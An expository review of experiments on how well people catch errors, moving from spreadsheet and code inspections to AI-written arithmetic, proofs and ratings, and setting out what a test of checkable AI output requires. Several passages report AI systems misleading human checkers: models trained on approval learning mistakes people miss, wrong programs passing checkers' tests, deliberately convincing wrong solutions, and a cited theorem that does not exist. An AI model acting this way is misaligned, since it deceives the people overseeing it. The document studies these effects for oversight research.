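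Direct evidence shows that the errors differed in difficulty. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) reports that catch rates in this experiment came close to 90% only for typing and pointing errors in short formulas. Even these slips were much harder to find in long formulas. If each checker has a 10% chance of catching an error, it would take 29 checkers to have a 95% chance of catching it, even if they were independent. Three of the errors in Anderson's test were harder to catch than that.

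Differences in skill between the students are a less likely explanation. If Panko formed the groups at random, weak checkers would be as likely to be grouped with strong checkers as with other weak ones, and the groups would still average 95%.

### What checkers gain by meeting

Panko's groups inspected the spreadsheet again together, but no group found an error that all its members had missed alone, and one group left out an error that a member had already found. Groups did better than individuals only because they pooled their members' three lists. The improvement was greatest for the errors that were hardest for individuals to find.

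The lack of new finds is surprising. Twenty groups looked for eight errors each, 160 in total, and missed about 27. If each student had even a 10% chance of noticing a missed error on the second reading, the groups should have found about seven of those 27. Panko tried to prevent hasty inspection, but the groups may still have mostly just compared lists. If they did reread carefully, then people who miss an error once must be very likely to miss it again, and rereading is a poor substitute for a new checker.

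Studies of professional programmers differ on how much meetings help find errors. McCarthy, Porter and colleagues' *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* describes a study of 20 design inspections at AT&T in which people first noticed only about 5% of the errors at the meeting. In a later study of code inspections at the same company, the figure was about a third.

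Part of the explanation may be that people prepared differently. Some developers searched for errors on their own and used the meeting to report them. Others read the code beforehand only to become familiar with it, then searched for errors at the meeting. Meetings with certain developers produced many new finds, whichever team those developers were on. McCarthy and colleagues also reviewed the notes from 40% of the code inspections and found that only 30% of the new finds had followed a visible discussion. The others may have come from people reading the code a second time.

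A fair test of meetings would have some teams meet while others spend the same time on a second reading alone. McCarthy and colleagues designed such an experiment, but their first run had only 21 students, too few for a conclusion. A column in Communications of the ACM reports that Porter and Johnson found meetings neither more nor less effective than the same number of people working separately. In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, 59 experienced professionals used seven methods to test a small program. In the most effective methods, pairs worked independently and then pooled their findings.

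Meetings may be more useful for dealing with false alarms, because combining checkers' lists keeps their mistaken objections too. Suppose three independent checkers each reject 60% of wrong texts and 10% of right ones. If one objection is enough to reject a text, the group rejects 94% of the wrong texts, but also 27% of the right ones. If two of the three have to object, the group rejects only 3% of the right texts, but it catches 65% of the wrong ones, little better than the 60% one checker catches alone. A group that discusses each objection could do better than either rule, if its members recognise a real error when someone points it out.

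### Two reviewers or four?

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) describes the longest experiment on team size. From June 1994 to December 1995, the experiment followed 88 inspections of a program that Lucent Technologies was writing for its telephone switches. These are the inspections in which longer preparation went with only slightly more errors found.

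Whenever a programmer finished a piece of code, usually about 300 lines, the researchers randomly chose how to inspect it:

- with one, two or four reviewers in a team;
- with one team or with two separate teams, though never two teams of four;
- where there were two teams, with or without the author correcting the first team's finds before the second team started.

They also drew the reviewers at random, mostly from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Each reviewer searched alone before the team met with the author.

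A single reviewer found fewer errors per 1,000 lines than a team of two. Teams of four did no better than teams of two, although they took significantly more working hours. Two people found about as many errors working separately as together, and four people found about as many in two pairs as in one team.

Under most arrangements, inspections took a median of about 10 working days from the request to the end of the meeting, whatever the size of the team. The median was 20 days when two pairs inspected the code in turn and the author made corrections in between. The researchers dropped this procedure after only four inspections, partly because of the delay. Pairs who worked this way found no more errors than pairs who inspected code during the same period without waiting for corrections.

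The result for teams of four is hard to explain. If lone inspectors catch 20% to 40% of errors, as in most experiments with code, then four people should find a third to two thirds more errors than two, according to the independence formula. Duplicated work can't explain the shortfall, because members of the same team seldom found the same errors. Porter and colleagues note that larger teams dismissed a larger share of their members' objections at the meeting, and some of those objections may have been right.

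The experiment may also have missed a moderate benefit. Reviewers typically found about 12 errors per 1,000 lines, or roughly four in each piece of code, and only 13 inspections used a single team of four. The researchers' simulations suggested that the experiment could detect quite small differences, but the simulated code contained 53 to 107 errors per 1,000 lines, and nobody knew how many the real code contained.

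A later analysis by Porter and colleagues found that the number of errors detected depended much more on which reviewers were chosen and on the code itself than on the size or number of teams. According to slides from the University of Maryland (2010), the way the inspection was organised explained about 2% of the variation, while the reviewers and the size and function of the code explained about 50%. Some of that 50% arises because longer code contains more errors. Still, a manager with four reviewers might do better to pick the best two than to use them all.

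### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Knowing how many errors are left helps in deciding whether a text needs another checker, but checkers' own impressions are an uncertain guide. Panko's students were overconfident when they worked alone, and Panko suggests this is because people are aware of the errors they fix but have no idea how many remain. Professionals may judge this better. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) cites a study in which inspectors' estimates of the share of errors they had found were accurate on average.

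Capture-recapture is a more formal method, which biologists use to count animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second sample. If half of the second sample is marked, the first sample probably contained about half the population. With written reasoning, the errors are the animals and each checker's list is a sample. The estimate of how many flaws reviewers had found in papers from *Nature* and its sister journals used the same logic and the same assumptions of independence and equal difficulty.

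Suppose one checker finds 12 errors in a long proof and another finds 10, including six that the first also found.

| | Second checker found it | Second checker missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First checker found it | 6 | 6 |
| First checker missed it | 4 | ? |

The second checker caught six of the first checker's 12 errors, which suggests a catch rate of 50%. If that rate holds for the whole proof, the 10 errors on the second list are half of the total, so there are 20. Together the checkers found 16, which leaves four. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, give a formula for the missing cell:

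errors nobody found ≈ (found only by the first × found only by the second) ÷ found by both

Here it gives 6 × 4 ÷ 6 = 4.

Suppose the proof contains ten more errors, all of which depend on a theorem that neither checker understands. Neither checker would list them, so the table would stay the same and the estimate would still be four, although 14 errors would remain.

The estimate is too low even when checkers sometimes catch the hard errors. For example, a text might have 100 errors, half of which each checker catches 96% of the time and half 30% of the time, as in the explanation of Panko's results. Two checkers would each find about 63 errors, and about 51 of these, mostly easy ones, would be on both lists. The formula would therefore estimate a total of about 78 errors, with about three still undiscovered, when about 25 actually remain undiscovered.

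Briand and colleagues tested the method on eight versions of software requirements, each containing 15 to 29 errors that the researchers already knew about. NASA professionals had searched these documents for errors, and the researchers compared the lists from every possible combination of inspectors. With two inspectors, the simple formula typically underestimated the total number of errors by 45%. The researchers recommend using at least four inspectors and a more elaborate formula that allows for some errors being harder to find.

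Estimates can also be too high, especially when checkers look for different kinds of error and their lists overlap little. When there is no overlap, the formula divides by zero. Porter and colleagues tried capture-recapture on the Lucent inspections but abandoned it, partly because reviewers often found completely different errors. In *Evaluation of capture-recapture models*, which used natural errors in documents from a university course, the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two.

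An older version of the method needs only one checker. In 1972 Mills proposed planting errors in a program and using the share that a tester found to estimate how many natural errors remained. If the tester finds eight of ten planted errors and 20 natural ones, the program should contain about 25 natural errors, with about five still to find. Musa and colleagues, cited by Briand and colleagues, objected that planted errors are much easier to find than natural ones. If so, the tester found less than 80% of the natural errors, and more than five remain.

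A rough estimate may still be good enough for deciding whether to check a text again. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated pairs of inspectors, varying their skill and the proportion of hard errors. A version of the two-checker formula corrected for small samples led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting a second time. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to bring in another checker, but a low one is less informative because two checkers who miss the same errors will also produce a low estimate.

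## How well do people find errors in AI-written reasoning?

Only a few experiments have measured how many errors people catch in AI output, and the results depend heavily on the task. Students caught most of the errors planted in short arithmetic solutions, especially in interactive formats. People with teaching experience caught fewer than half of the errors planted in an AI system's ratings of videos. Mathematicians who refereed AI-written proofs of research problems largely agreed on which ones failed, but nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed by every referee.

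### Training a model to write solutions that people can check

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first direct test of whether training changes how well people can check a model's reasoning. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school arithmetic problems and rewarded it only for reaching the right answer. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although it still reached the right answers.

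The researchers then tried rewarding the model for convincing a much smaller one as well. Each round of this training had two steps:

1. They trained the small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. They trained the large model to write right solutions that the verifier would accept. On instruction, it also had to write wrong solutions that the verifier would accept.

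In the next round, a new verifier learned from a mix that included the latest solutions of both kinds. Over several rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool. This worked when training the verifier took about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the computing power used for the large model. When the two models were the same size, the solutions became hard to read, though different settings might have prevented this.

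Seventy-five paid checkers judged solutions from different stages of both kinds of training. They had 45 seconds for each solution, saw equal numbers of right and wrong ones, and never learned whether their verdicts were correct. They made 15,983 judgments, or about 213 each.

The checkers could reliably judge the original model's solutions. As training for right answers alone went on, the checkers became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model often got wrong. After the training with verifiers, they judged the model's solutions as well as they had judged the original model's. The model trained with verifiers solved far more problems than the original, but fewer than the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap in problems solved a "legibility tax".

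Giving up some accuracy for solutions that are easier to check can be worthwhile, because fewer of the solutions people accept may be wrong. Suppose one model solves 90 of 100 problems and checkers catch half of its wrong solutions, while another solves 80 and checkers catch 90% of its wrong solutions. If checkers accept every right solution, five of the first model's 95 accepted solutions are wrong (5.3%), compared with two of the second model's 82 (2.4%).

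The 45-second time limit makes the experiment harder to interpret. A checker may fail to judge a long solution because there isn't time to read it, and might do well with five minutes. The answer key also counted a solution as right if its final answer was right, although the instructions told checkers to judge the solution itself. A checker who rejected a solution for a faulty step that didn't affect the answer would have been marked wrong.

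The researchers also left out four checkers who did no better than chance and all problems for which they had only right or only wrong solutions. The results therefore apply to fairly competent checkers and to problems that the model solved only some of the time.

In an earlier pilot, ten checkers had a minute to judge each of the deliberately misleading solutions. They did fairly well, but worse on solutions from later rounds, which had subtler flaws. However, they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results, and Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed. More generally, training a model on checkers' approval can make the checkers more likely to accept its wrong answers.

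### Small errors and well-written answers

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether people notice when an AI system's judgment is wrong. The system scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and gives a reason for each score. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons and rated how much they agreed with each one from 1 to 5. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned participants that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the changes.

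Dong and colleagues counted an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as a catch. By this measure, participants caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the scores that were about right, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 51% of the scores that were too high and 40% of those that were too low. Larger errors were easier to catch:

| Size of the planted error | Catch rate | d′, with 10% false alarms |
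|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.7 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.1 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.4 |

One reason for the low catch rates is that scoring a video is partly a matter of opinion. When participants scored the videos on their own, their scores on a single criterion had a standard deviation of about one point. A score that was two points off may have looked like a colleague's disagreement rather than an error. Errors in a proof or a calculation are less open to debate, so people may catch them at different rates.

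The experiment may also overstate how many errors people would catch in ordinary use. The researchers planted 34 errors but excluded eight, either because the experts disagreed too much about the right score or because nobody could have verified the error from the video alone. In addition, a single researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, which affects what counted as a false alarm.

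Participants seldom changed their own scores after seeing the AI's, revising 21% of them when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was about right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI score without revising their own. This isn't a failure of checking, because someone who thinks the AI is wrong has no reason to revise.

Outside experiments, people also decide whether to check at all. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% reported checking AI output at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they checked rarely or never.

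Some people said they checked because they had seen the AI make mistakes. Others said they were responsible for the result at work or didn't want to look foolish. Those who didn't check often said that they trusted the AI or used it only for unimportant things. Some said that checking would defeat the purpose of using AI, which was to save time.

A quarter of the 890 people said they compared the output with other sources, such as websites found through a search engine. This can work well for established facts, but it doesn't help with an argument that nobody else has published. Another 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. As Kelley and colleagues point out, people who wait for a suspicious sign may not check output whose errors are hard to see. The survey relies on self-reports, so it can't show how often people really check or how many errors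 they find.

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem among people evaluating AI answers. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface features such as fluency and let some wrong but well-written answers pass. The researchers also changed the scoring forms between rounds, so denser tasks may not be the only cause.

### Which steps influenced the model?

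A reader might want to know how an AI model reached its answer as well as whether the answer is right. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which steps in a reasoning text influenced later ones. The models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote the texts while solving school arithmetic problems.

To make an answer key, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a chosen later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the deleted one as an influence. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier ones, only one of which had influenced the target.

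Participants chose the right sentence 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The best participant scored 48%, and people who took longer over a question did no better. Participants averaged 38% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 21% on Qwen-3's, which is below chance. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

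One example shows why the task is so hard. In a problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the target sentence gave the length of each sprint. Deleting an earlier sentence that also stated the length made no difference, presumably because the problem already gave it. Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did change what the model wrote.

This did not test error detection, because the models had solved every problem correctly and nobody had to judge whether a step was right. A reader can confirm that three 60-metre sprints make 180 metres without knowing which sentence led the model to calculate this.

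### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

The most detailed evidence on expert material comes from *First Proof Second Batch*, which describes how four AI systems attempted ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. The systems wrote 39 proofs of up to 12 pages. In June 2026, thirty mathematicians met at Harvard for two days to referee them. Two or three referees read each proof without knowing which system had written it, and no referee had more than four to read.

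The referees gave most weight to correctness and chose one of four ratings. Proofs passed if they needed only minor revisions and failed if they needed major ones. To decide whether a revision was minor or major, referees asked whether a specialist could fix the problem reliably enough that nobody would need to review the correction. The editors then combined the referees' ratings into one decision.

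| Editors' decision | Number of proofs |
|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 5 |
| Minor revisions | 12 |
| Major revisions | 3 |
| Reject | 19 |

The referees agreed closely on which proofs failed. Barkallah and colleagues later left out the weakest system and selected proofs that every referee had found seriously flawed or that every referee had rated essentially flawless. Their selection contains 13 flawed proofs, as many as the editors had failed from the other three systems, so apparently no referee would have passed any of these 13. The editors' summaries don't mention any proof that one referee would have passed and another failed.

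The reported disagreements are smaller. On one proof, a referee wanted minor revisions to the wording and another considered it essentially flawless. On another, the referees debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions, because it relied on a supposedly known fact that is not in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof of it, but concluded that finding one would take substantial work.

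This is far more agreement than journal reviewers usually reach, but the conditions made agreement easier. At least five of the 22 failed proofs contained an explicit statement that they were incomplete, and others were proofs of a different theorem or attempts to prove something false. Some referees' comments show that they knew the problem author's solution and could compare the AI's proof with it. The referees were also allowed to ask one another mathematical questions, so their verdicts were not fully independent.

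Some of the errors would have been hard for other readers to find. One proof depended on a known result holding everywhere, but the result holds only "almost everywhere", which allows for a negligible set of exceptions. All three referees recommended rejecting the proof, but the editors thought a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error.

In another proof, the AI easily derived the result from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed, but someone who checked the reasoning and not the citation would have found nothing wrong.

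The AI systems often explained routine steps in great detail and passed over the hardest ones, sometimes with a phrase such as "standard arguments" or a reference to a paper that didn't support the claim. A referee who checks every line of such a proof equally closely will spend most of their time on the parts least likely to be wrong.

Correct proofs could also be hard to check. One referee rated a proof essentially flawless but found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line" because its technical arguments were tangled together and poorly motivated. In another proof, a referee questioned a step that turned out to follow directly from a textbook formula.

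We can't calculate a catch rate from the referees' agreement, because they may all have missed the same errors. A proof can also pass without solving the whole problem. One problem asked which probabilities satisfy a certain inequality, and a proof that settled only some of them passed with minor revisions. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that another system, Ansatz, got ten passes on the same ten problems, but cautions that these are not ten complete proofs.

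Wrong proofs also take up experts' time. According to *From Solvers to Research*, the organisers' evaluation of the third batch counts the burden of reading an incorrect proof.

### What people still have to read in a computer-checked proof

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Mathematicians could not have read most of the manuscripts carefully in one day, so the three withdrawals don't show how many of the 722 contain errors.

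Judging 39 proofs for First Proof took 30 mathematicians two days. At the same rate, refereeing all 722 manuscripts would take about 555 mathematicians two days, and many of them would have to be specialists in the same few fields.

Computers can do part of the checking. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Once Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to search the steps for a sign error or a missing case.

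People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript, that every definition is the intended one, and that the code doesn't assume anything it was supposed to prove. This usually means reading much less than the whole proof, but it requires knowledge of the subject.

In one of the First Proof failures, the AI invented a wrong definition of the problem's central concept. In another, it proved a weaker theorem than the one the problem asked for. Lean would accept valid proofs of either kind, because it can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician wanted to prove.

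That still leaves about 400 manuscripts without code. For those, people have to check the reasoning itself, perhaps with help from other AI systems.

### AI critics

An AI critic points out possible errors for a person to confirm or dismiss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that AI critics caught more bugs in program code than paid human reviewers did. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones. In an experiment by Tufano and colleagues, however, starting from ChatGPT's review did not help programmers find more faults.

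Other researchers tried debate, in which two people or AI models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Kirchner and colleagues summarise the early results. In 2022, debates between people did not make judges with limited time more accurate. By 2023, another experiment had found that human judges did better after a debate than after hearing one adviser who might be honest or deceptive. In 2024, Khan and colleagues showed that AI debaters trained only to be persuasive could help non-expert human judges.

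Most of these experiments used questions about a story, and the debaters often supported their arguments with verified quotations from it. A judge who sees the right quotation may be able to settle the question immediately. That is much harder when the dispute is about a step in a proof that the judge doesn't understand.

In the teaching-video experiment, which is more recent, participants moved closer to the reference scores after seeing the AI's comments. On scores that the researchers had not altered, their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. The improvement was smaller, between 0.05 and 0.10 points, when the reference scores were based only on the participants' own first ratings. No group scored the videos a second time without AI help, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

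The AI also found at least one error that everyone else had missed. A biology video placed DNA copying in the first phase of meiosis, but it happens before meiosis begins. All 12 participants had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they didn't know enough to judge it. A critic can be especially useful when people lack the relevant knowledge, because they won't find the error by reading more carefully but can look up a specific claim once someone has questioned it.

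Critics also find many of the errors in research-level proofs. Barkallah and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on their 16 First Proof submissions, in which referees had found 24 errors. When the model read each proof as a whole, it found 54% of the errors in a single run. They also had the model rewrite each proof as a series of small modules, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument, and then check every module separately. With this method it found 66% of the errors, and 71% after several runs.

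There were so few errors that the gap between 54% and 66% is a difference of only about three errors. In single runs of both methods, roughly a quarter of the model's objections matched nothing in the referees' reports, though some of these objections may have identified real errors. The researchers did not give the objections to human checkers, so we don't know whether mathematicians would catch more errors with them or stop looking at the parts the model had passed. GPT-5.5 is no longer the strongest model, and newer ones may find more errors.

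A person still has to judge whether each reported error is real. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed the errors that an AI judge had reported in AI-written proofs. They confirmed 26 but overturned three others that all had the same cause. The judge had compared the AI's proofs with a human proof that also covered cubes, and had treated the missing cube case as an error. The problem did not require the cube case, so the AI's proofs were complete.

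## What must an experiment show before AI output can be called checkable?

An experiment must show that particular people, under their normal working conditions, reject nearly all of an AI system's wrong outputs and accept most of its right ones. No field has agreed on a standard for this. The requirements below are inferences from experiments on human checkers and from simple arithmetic, and others might reasonably set them differently.

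### The form of the claim

"People can check this system's reasoning" is too vague to test. Anyone who makes the claim should state:

- who the checkers are, and any test they had to pass before taking part;
- what the tasks are, for example school arithmetic or number theory proofs of up to 12 pages;
- how much time the checkers have, and whether they can use aids such as a calculator, the cited papers or an AI critic;
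- what kinds of error the outputs contain;
- which version of which model wrote them, and how anyone selected them;
- what share of right outputs the checkers accept (completeness) and what share of wrong outputs they reject (soundness).

For example, someone might claim that number theorists who have four hours and the cited papers accept at least 90% of a particular model's correct proofs and reject at least 95% of its wrong ones. A claim about the same number theorists with only 45 seconds would need a separate test.

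Experimenters often drop weak or careless participants, which narrows what their results show. Kirchner and colleagues left out four checkers who did no better than chance. Zhou and colleagues left out four of their 129 students for averaging less than 20 or more than 400 seconds per solution. Both decisions are reasonable, but an organisation that relies on the results would have to screen its own checkers the same way.

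AI models are cheaper than human checkers but can't replace them in these experiments. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how much a strong model's reasoning helps weaker models reach the right answer. Helping a model do this is different from helping a reader notice that an answer is wrong, and people may struggle with different things than a weak model does. Tests on AI models are better suited to choosing which outputs or formats to test on people.

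A new version of a model also needs its own test before its output can be called checkable, because retraining may change which mistakes the model makes and how convincing they look.

### How many wrong outputs get through

The catch rate alone doesn't tell users how far they can trust the outputs that people accept. That depends on the base rate b, the catch rate h for wrong outputs and the false-alarm rate f for right ones. Checkers wrongly accept a share b(1 − h) of all outputs and rightly accept a share (1 − b)(1 − f), so:

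residual error rate = b(1 − h) ÷ [b(1 − h) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. Checkers catch 63% of these, the share of spreadsheet errors that Panko's students found working alone, and reject 10% of the right outputs. They accept 37 wrong outputs and 810 right ones, so 4.4% of the accepted outputs are wrong, compared with 10% before checking. To bring this down to 0.1%, they would have to catch about 99.2% of the wrong outputs.

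The table shows how the result depends on the base rate, with a false-alarm rate of 10% throughout.

| Wrong before checking | Wrong after checking, if people catch 63% | Catch rate needed for 1% | Catch rate needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| 1% | 0.4% | already 1% | 91.1% |

Checkers who are good enough when a model is accurate may therefore be far from good enough when the same model attempts harder problems. For example, referees failed 22 of the 39 proofs in First Proof's second batch.

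False alarms have less effect on the residual error rate. In the first example, eliminating them would lower the rate only from 4.4% to 3.9%. The main problem with false alarms is that they lead people to throw away correct outputs, in this case 90 of 900.

A checker that rarely objects to a correct step can still reject many correct long texts. If it wrongly objects to 1% of correct steps, and any objection leads to rejection, only about 61% of correct 50-step texts will pass (0.99⁵⁰). For 90% to pass, the rate per step would have to be about 0.2%. This calculation assumes that the objections are independent, which they may not be, so the experiment should measure verdicts on whole texts instead of calculating them from the error rate on single steps.

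### How many wrong outputs the experiment needs

To show with 95% confidence that checkers miss fewer than 1% of wrong outputs, an experiment must include at least 299 wrong outputs, and the checkers must catch them all. If checkers missed 1% of wrong outputs, they would catch all n in the experiment with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. With one miss, the experiment needs at least 473 wrong outputs, and with two, it needs 628.

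An experiment needs far fewer wrong outputs to support a weaker claim. Ruling out a miss rate of 10% or higher takes 29 wrong outputs with none missed, while ruling out 0.1% or higher takes 2,995.

These are minimum numbers, and a good group of checkers could easily fail such a test. People who miss only 0.5% of wrong outputs on average have a 22% chance of catching all 299. An experimenter who expects a few misses should set a larger sample size in advance rather than add outputs until the result looks good.

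The calculation also treats every judgment as independent. If ten people each judge 30 wrong outputs, the experiment has 300 judgments, but a careless person may account for many of the misses. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of judgments per person, and ρ measures how alike one person's judgments are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). With m = 30 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.9, so the 300 judgments carry about as much information as 77 independent ones.

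The same problem arises when many people read the same few texts. Suppose 30 people each judge the same ten wrong proofs and catch every error. Even if one in 20 of all wrong proofs contains an error that nobody like them can see, there is a 60% chance that none of these ten does. A better design has a few people read each of many proofs.

The analysis should allow for both kinds of clustering. Dong and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole videos, so they did not treat scores for the same video as independent. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on AI answers to factual questions and uses a statistical model that allows for differences among people and among questions.

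An experiment must include wrong outputs to show whether people can catch errors. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined assessments of ten mathematical results by AI and identified no confirmed substantive error remaining in the main results. This is good evidence that the model is accurate. But if all the proofs are right, the assessments can't show whether mathematicians would have rejected a wrong one.

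### Outputs that have already survived a check

Suppose an AI system can't solve a problem and writes ten different wrong solutions. A checker has a 90% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The checker will accept at least one wrong solution about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the operator then shows users only what the checker accepted, users will see a wrong answer that has passed a fairly good check.

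Selection also makes the remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose nine in ten wrong solutions contain an obvious mistake, which people catch 97% of the time, and the rest contain a subtle one, which people catch 27% of the time. The first checker then catches 90% of the wrong solutions on average. But 73% of those the first checker misses contain a subtle mistake, so a second, equally skilled checker would catch only about 46% of the missed solutions.

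Training can select for subtle mistakes too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward a model for answers that people approve of, usually using a program that predicts people's ratings. If raters tend to miss a certain kind of mistake, the model is rewarded for making it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether models learn to mislead people when nobody is trying to make them deceptive. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used two rewards, one based on judgments of answers to this task and the other on general ratings of chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing two simple tests, similar to the checks people made. People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for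 each program.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs caught before training | Wrong outputs caught after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 53% | 30% |
| Programs, simple tests | 70% | 52% |

The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but wrong programs now often passed every test the checkers wrote. The checkers were not simply making less effort, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for true correctness, its mistakes misled people far less often.

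These models were small and are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. The experiment still shows that people can catch a much smaller share of a model's errors after training than before it. The test should therefore use outputs from the fully trained model, after any ranking, revision or filtering by an AI critic.

An experiment should include natural errors as well as planted ones. Wen and colleagues tested a type of automatic detector that had worked almost perfectly on programs from a model deliberately trained to write faulty code. It did little better than chance on their own model's natural errors. People may also do well on planted errors and badly on natural ones.

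People may be especially bad at noticing AI errors if they rely on the signs that reveal human errors. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) reports that human reasoning tends to lose coherence when it leads to a wrong answer, while AI reasoning can stay coherent. A checker who looks for muddled arguments might therefore miss a model's mistakes.

Seeded errors are still useful for testing serious mistakes that a model makes too rarely to test otherwise. Experimenters should report separate catch rates for seeded errors and for errors the model made itself, since an average would depend on how many errors they planted. If users worry that a system might try to deceive them, the test also needs wrong outputs that a model has written to be convincing. Kirchner and colleagues tried such outputs on people only in their flawed pilot.

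### An answer key that is better than the checkers

If 2% of the outputs marked "wrong" in the answer key are right, perfect checkers will appear to miss 2% of errors. So the experiment could not confirm a miss rate below 1%, however many people took part.

Careful experts make mistakes at this level. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into a formal language and reviewed the translations. AI systems then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In another seven cases, the theorem was false as published because the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

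The answer key also has to match the claim. A model can reach the right answer by invalid reasoning, so a list of final answers can't be used to check the reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes an experiment with school-level problems in a format that let a computer check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the model's correct answers came with invalid reasoning. The researchers had trained this model on artificial data, so the share may be quite different for commercial systems.

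AI can help make the answer key if people also check some of the texts it passes. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, two experts reviewed the proofs that an AI judge had marked as wrong and a random 18 of the 371 that it had classified as taking a different route from the human proof. Even if all 18 were sound, up to 15% of the 371 could contain an error, at 95% confidence.

The people who make the answer key should commit to their verdicts before they see the AI's comments. The researcher who set the reference scores for Dong and colleagues did not do this. After the trial, fresh experts should examine every case in which the checkers disagree with the key, and a sample of cases in which the two agree. If they examine only the disagreements, corrections to the key will mostly favour the checkers.

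### Conditions like those of real use

Experimenters usually make about half of the outputs wrong, which gives them plenty of errors to study. In real use, wrong outputs may be much less common, and people may then catch a smaller share of them, as they do when searching images for rare targets. But testing people with rarer errors takes much more reading. If one output in 50 is wrong, people have to read about 15,000 outputs to see 299 wrong ones.

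A possible compromise is to assign checkers at random to two groups, one in which half of the outputs are wrong and one in which 5% are. With about 200 judgments of wrong outputs in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%. The second group would have to make 4,000 judgments in total, so this is practical only when each one takes no more than a few minutes.

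Checkers should also work for as long as they would in practice. Kirchner and colleagues limited each person to four hours in total to keep learning and fatigue from affecting the results. That makes sense for comparing two models, but an organisation that employs people to check outputs all day needs to know how well they check in the last hour of the day. The outputs should also be as long as those in real use, since a reader who checks one page well may lose track of a 12-page argument.

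Each person should record a verdict and a list of errors before seeing anyone else's opinion. If an organisation plans to have people work in pairs or with an AI critic, the experiment should test that arrangement. The result applies to the two working together, not to either one alone.

People who reject an output should also have to name the faulty step and explain what is wrong with it, which guards against lucky guesses.

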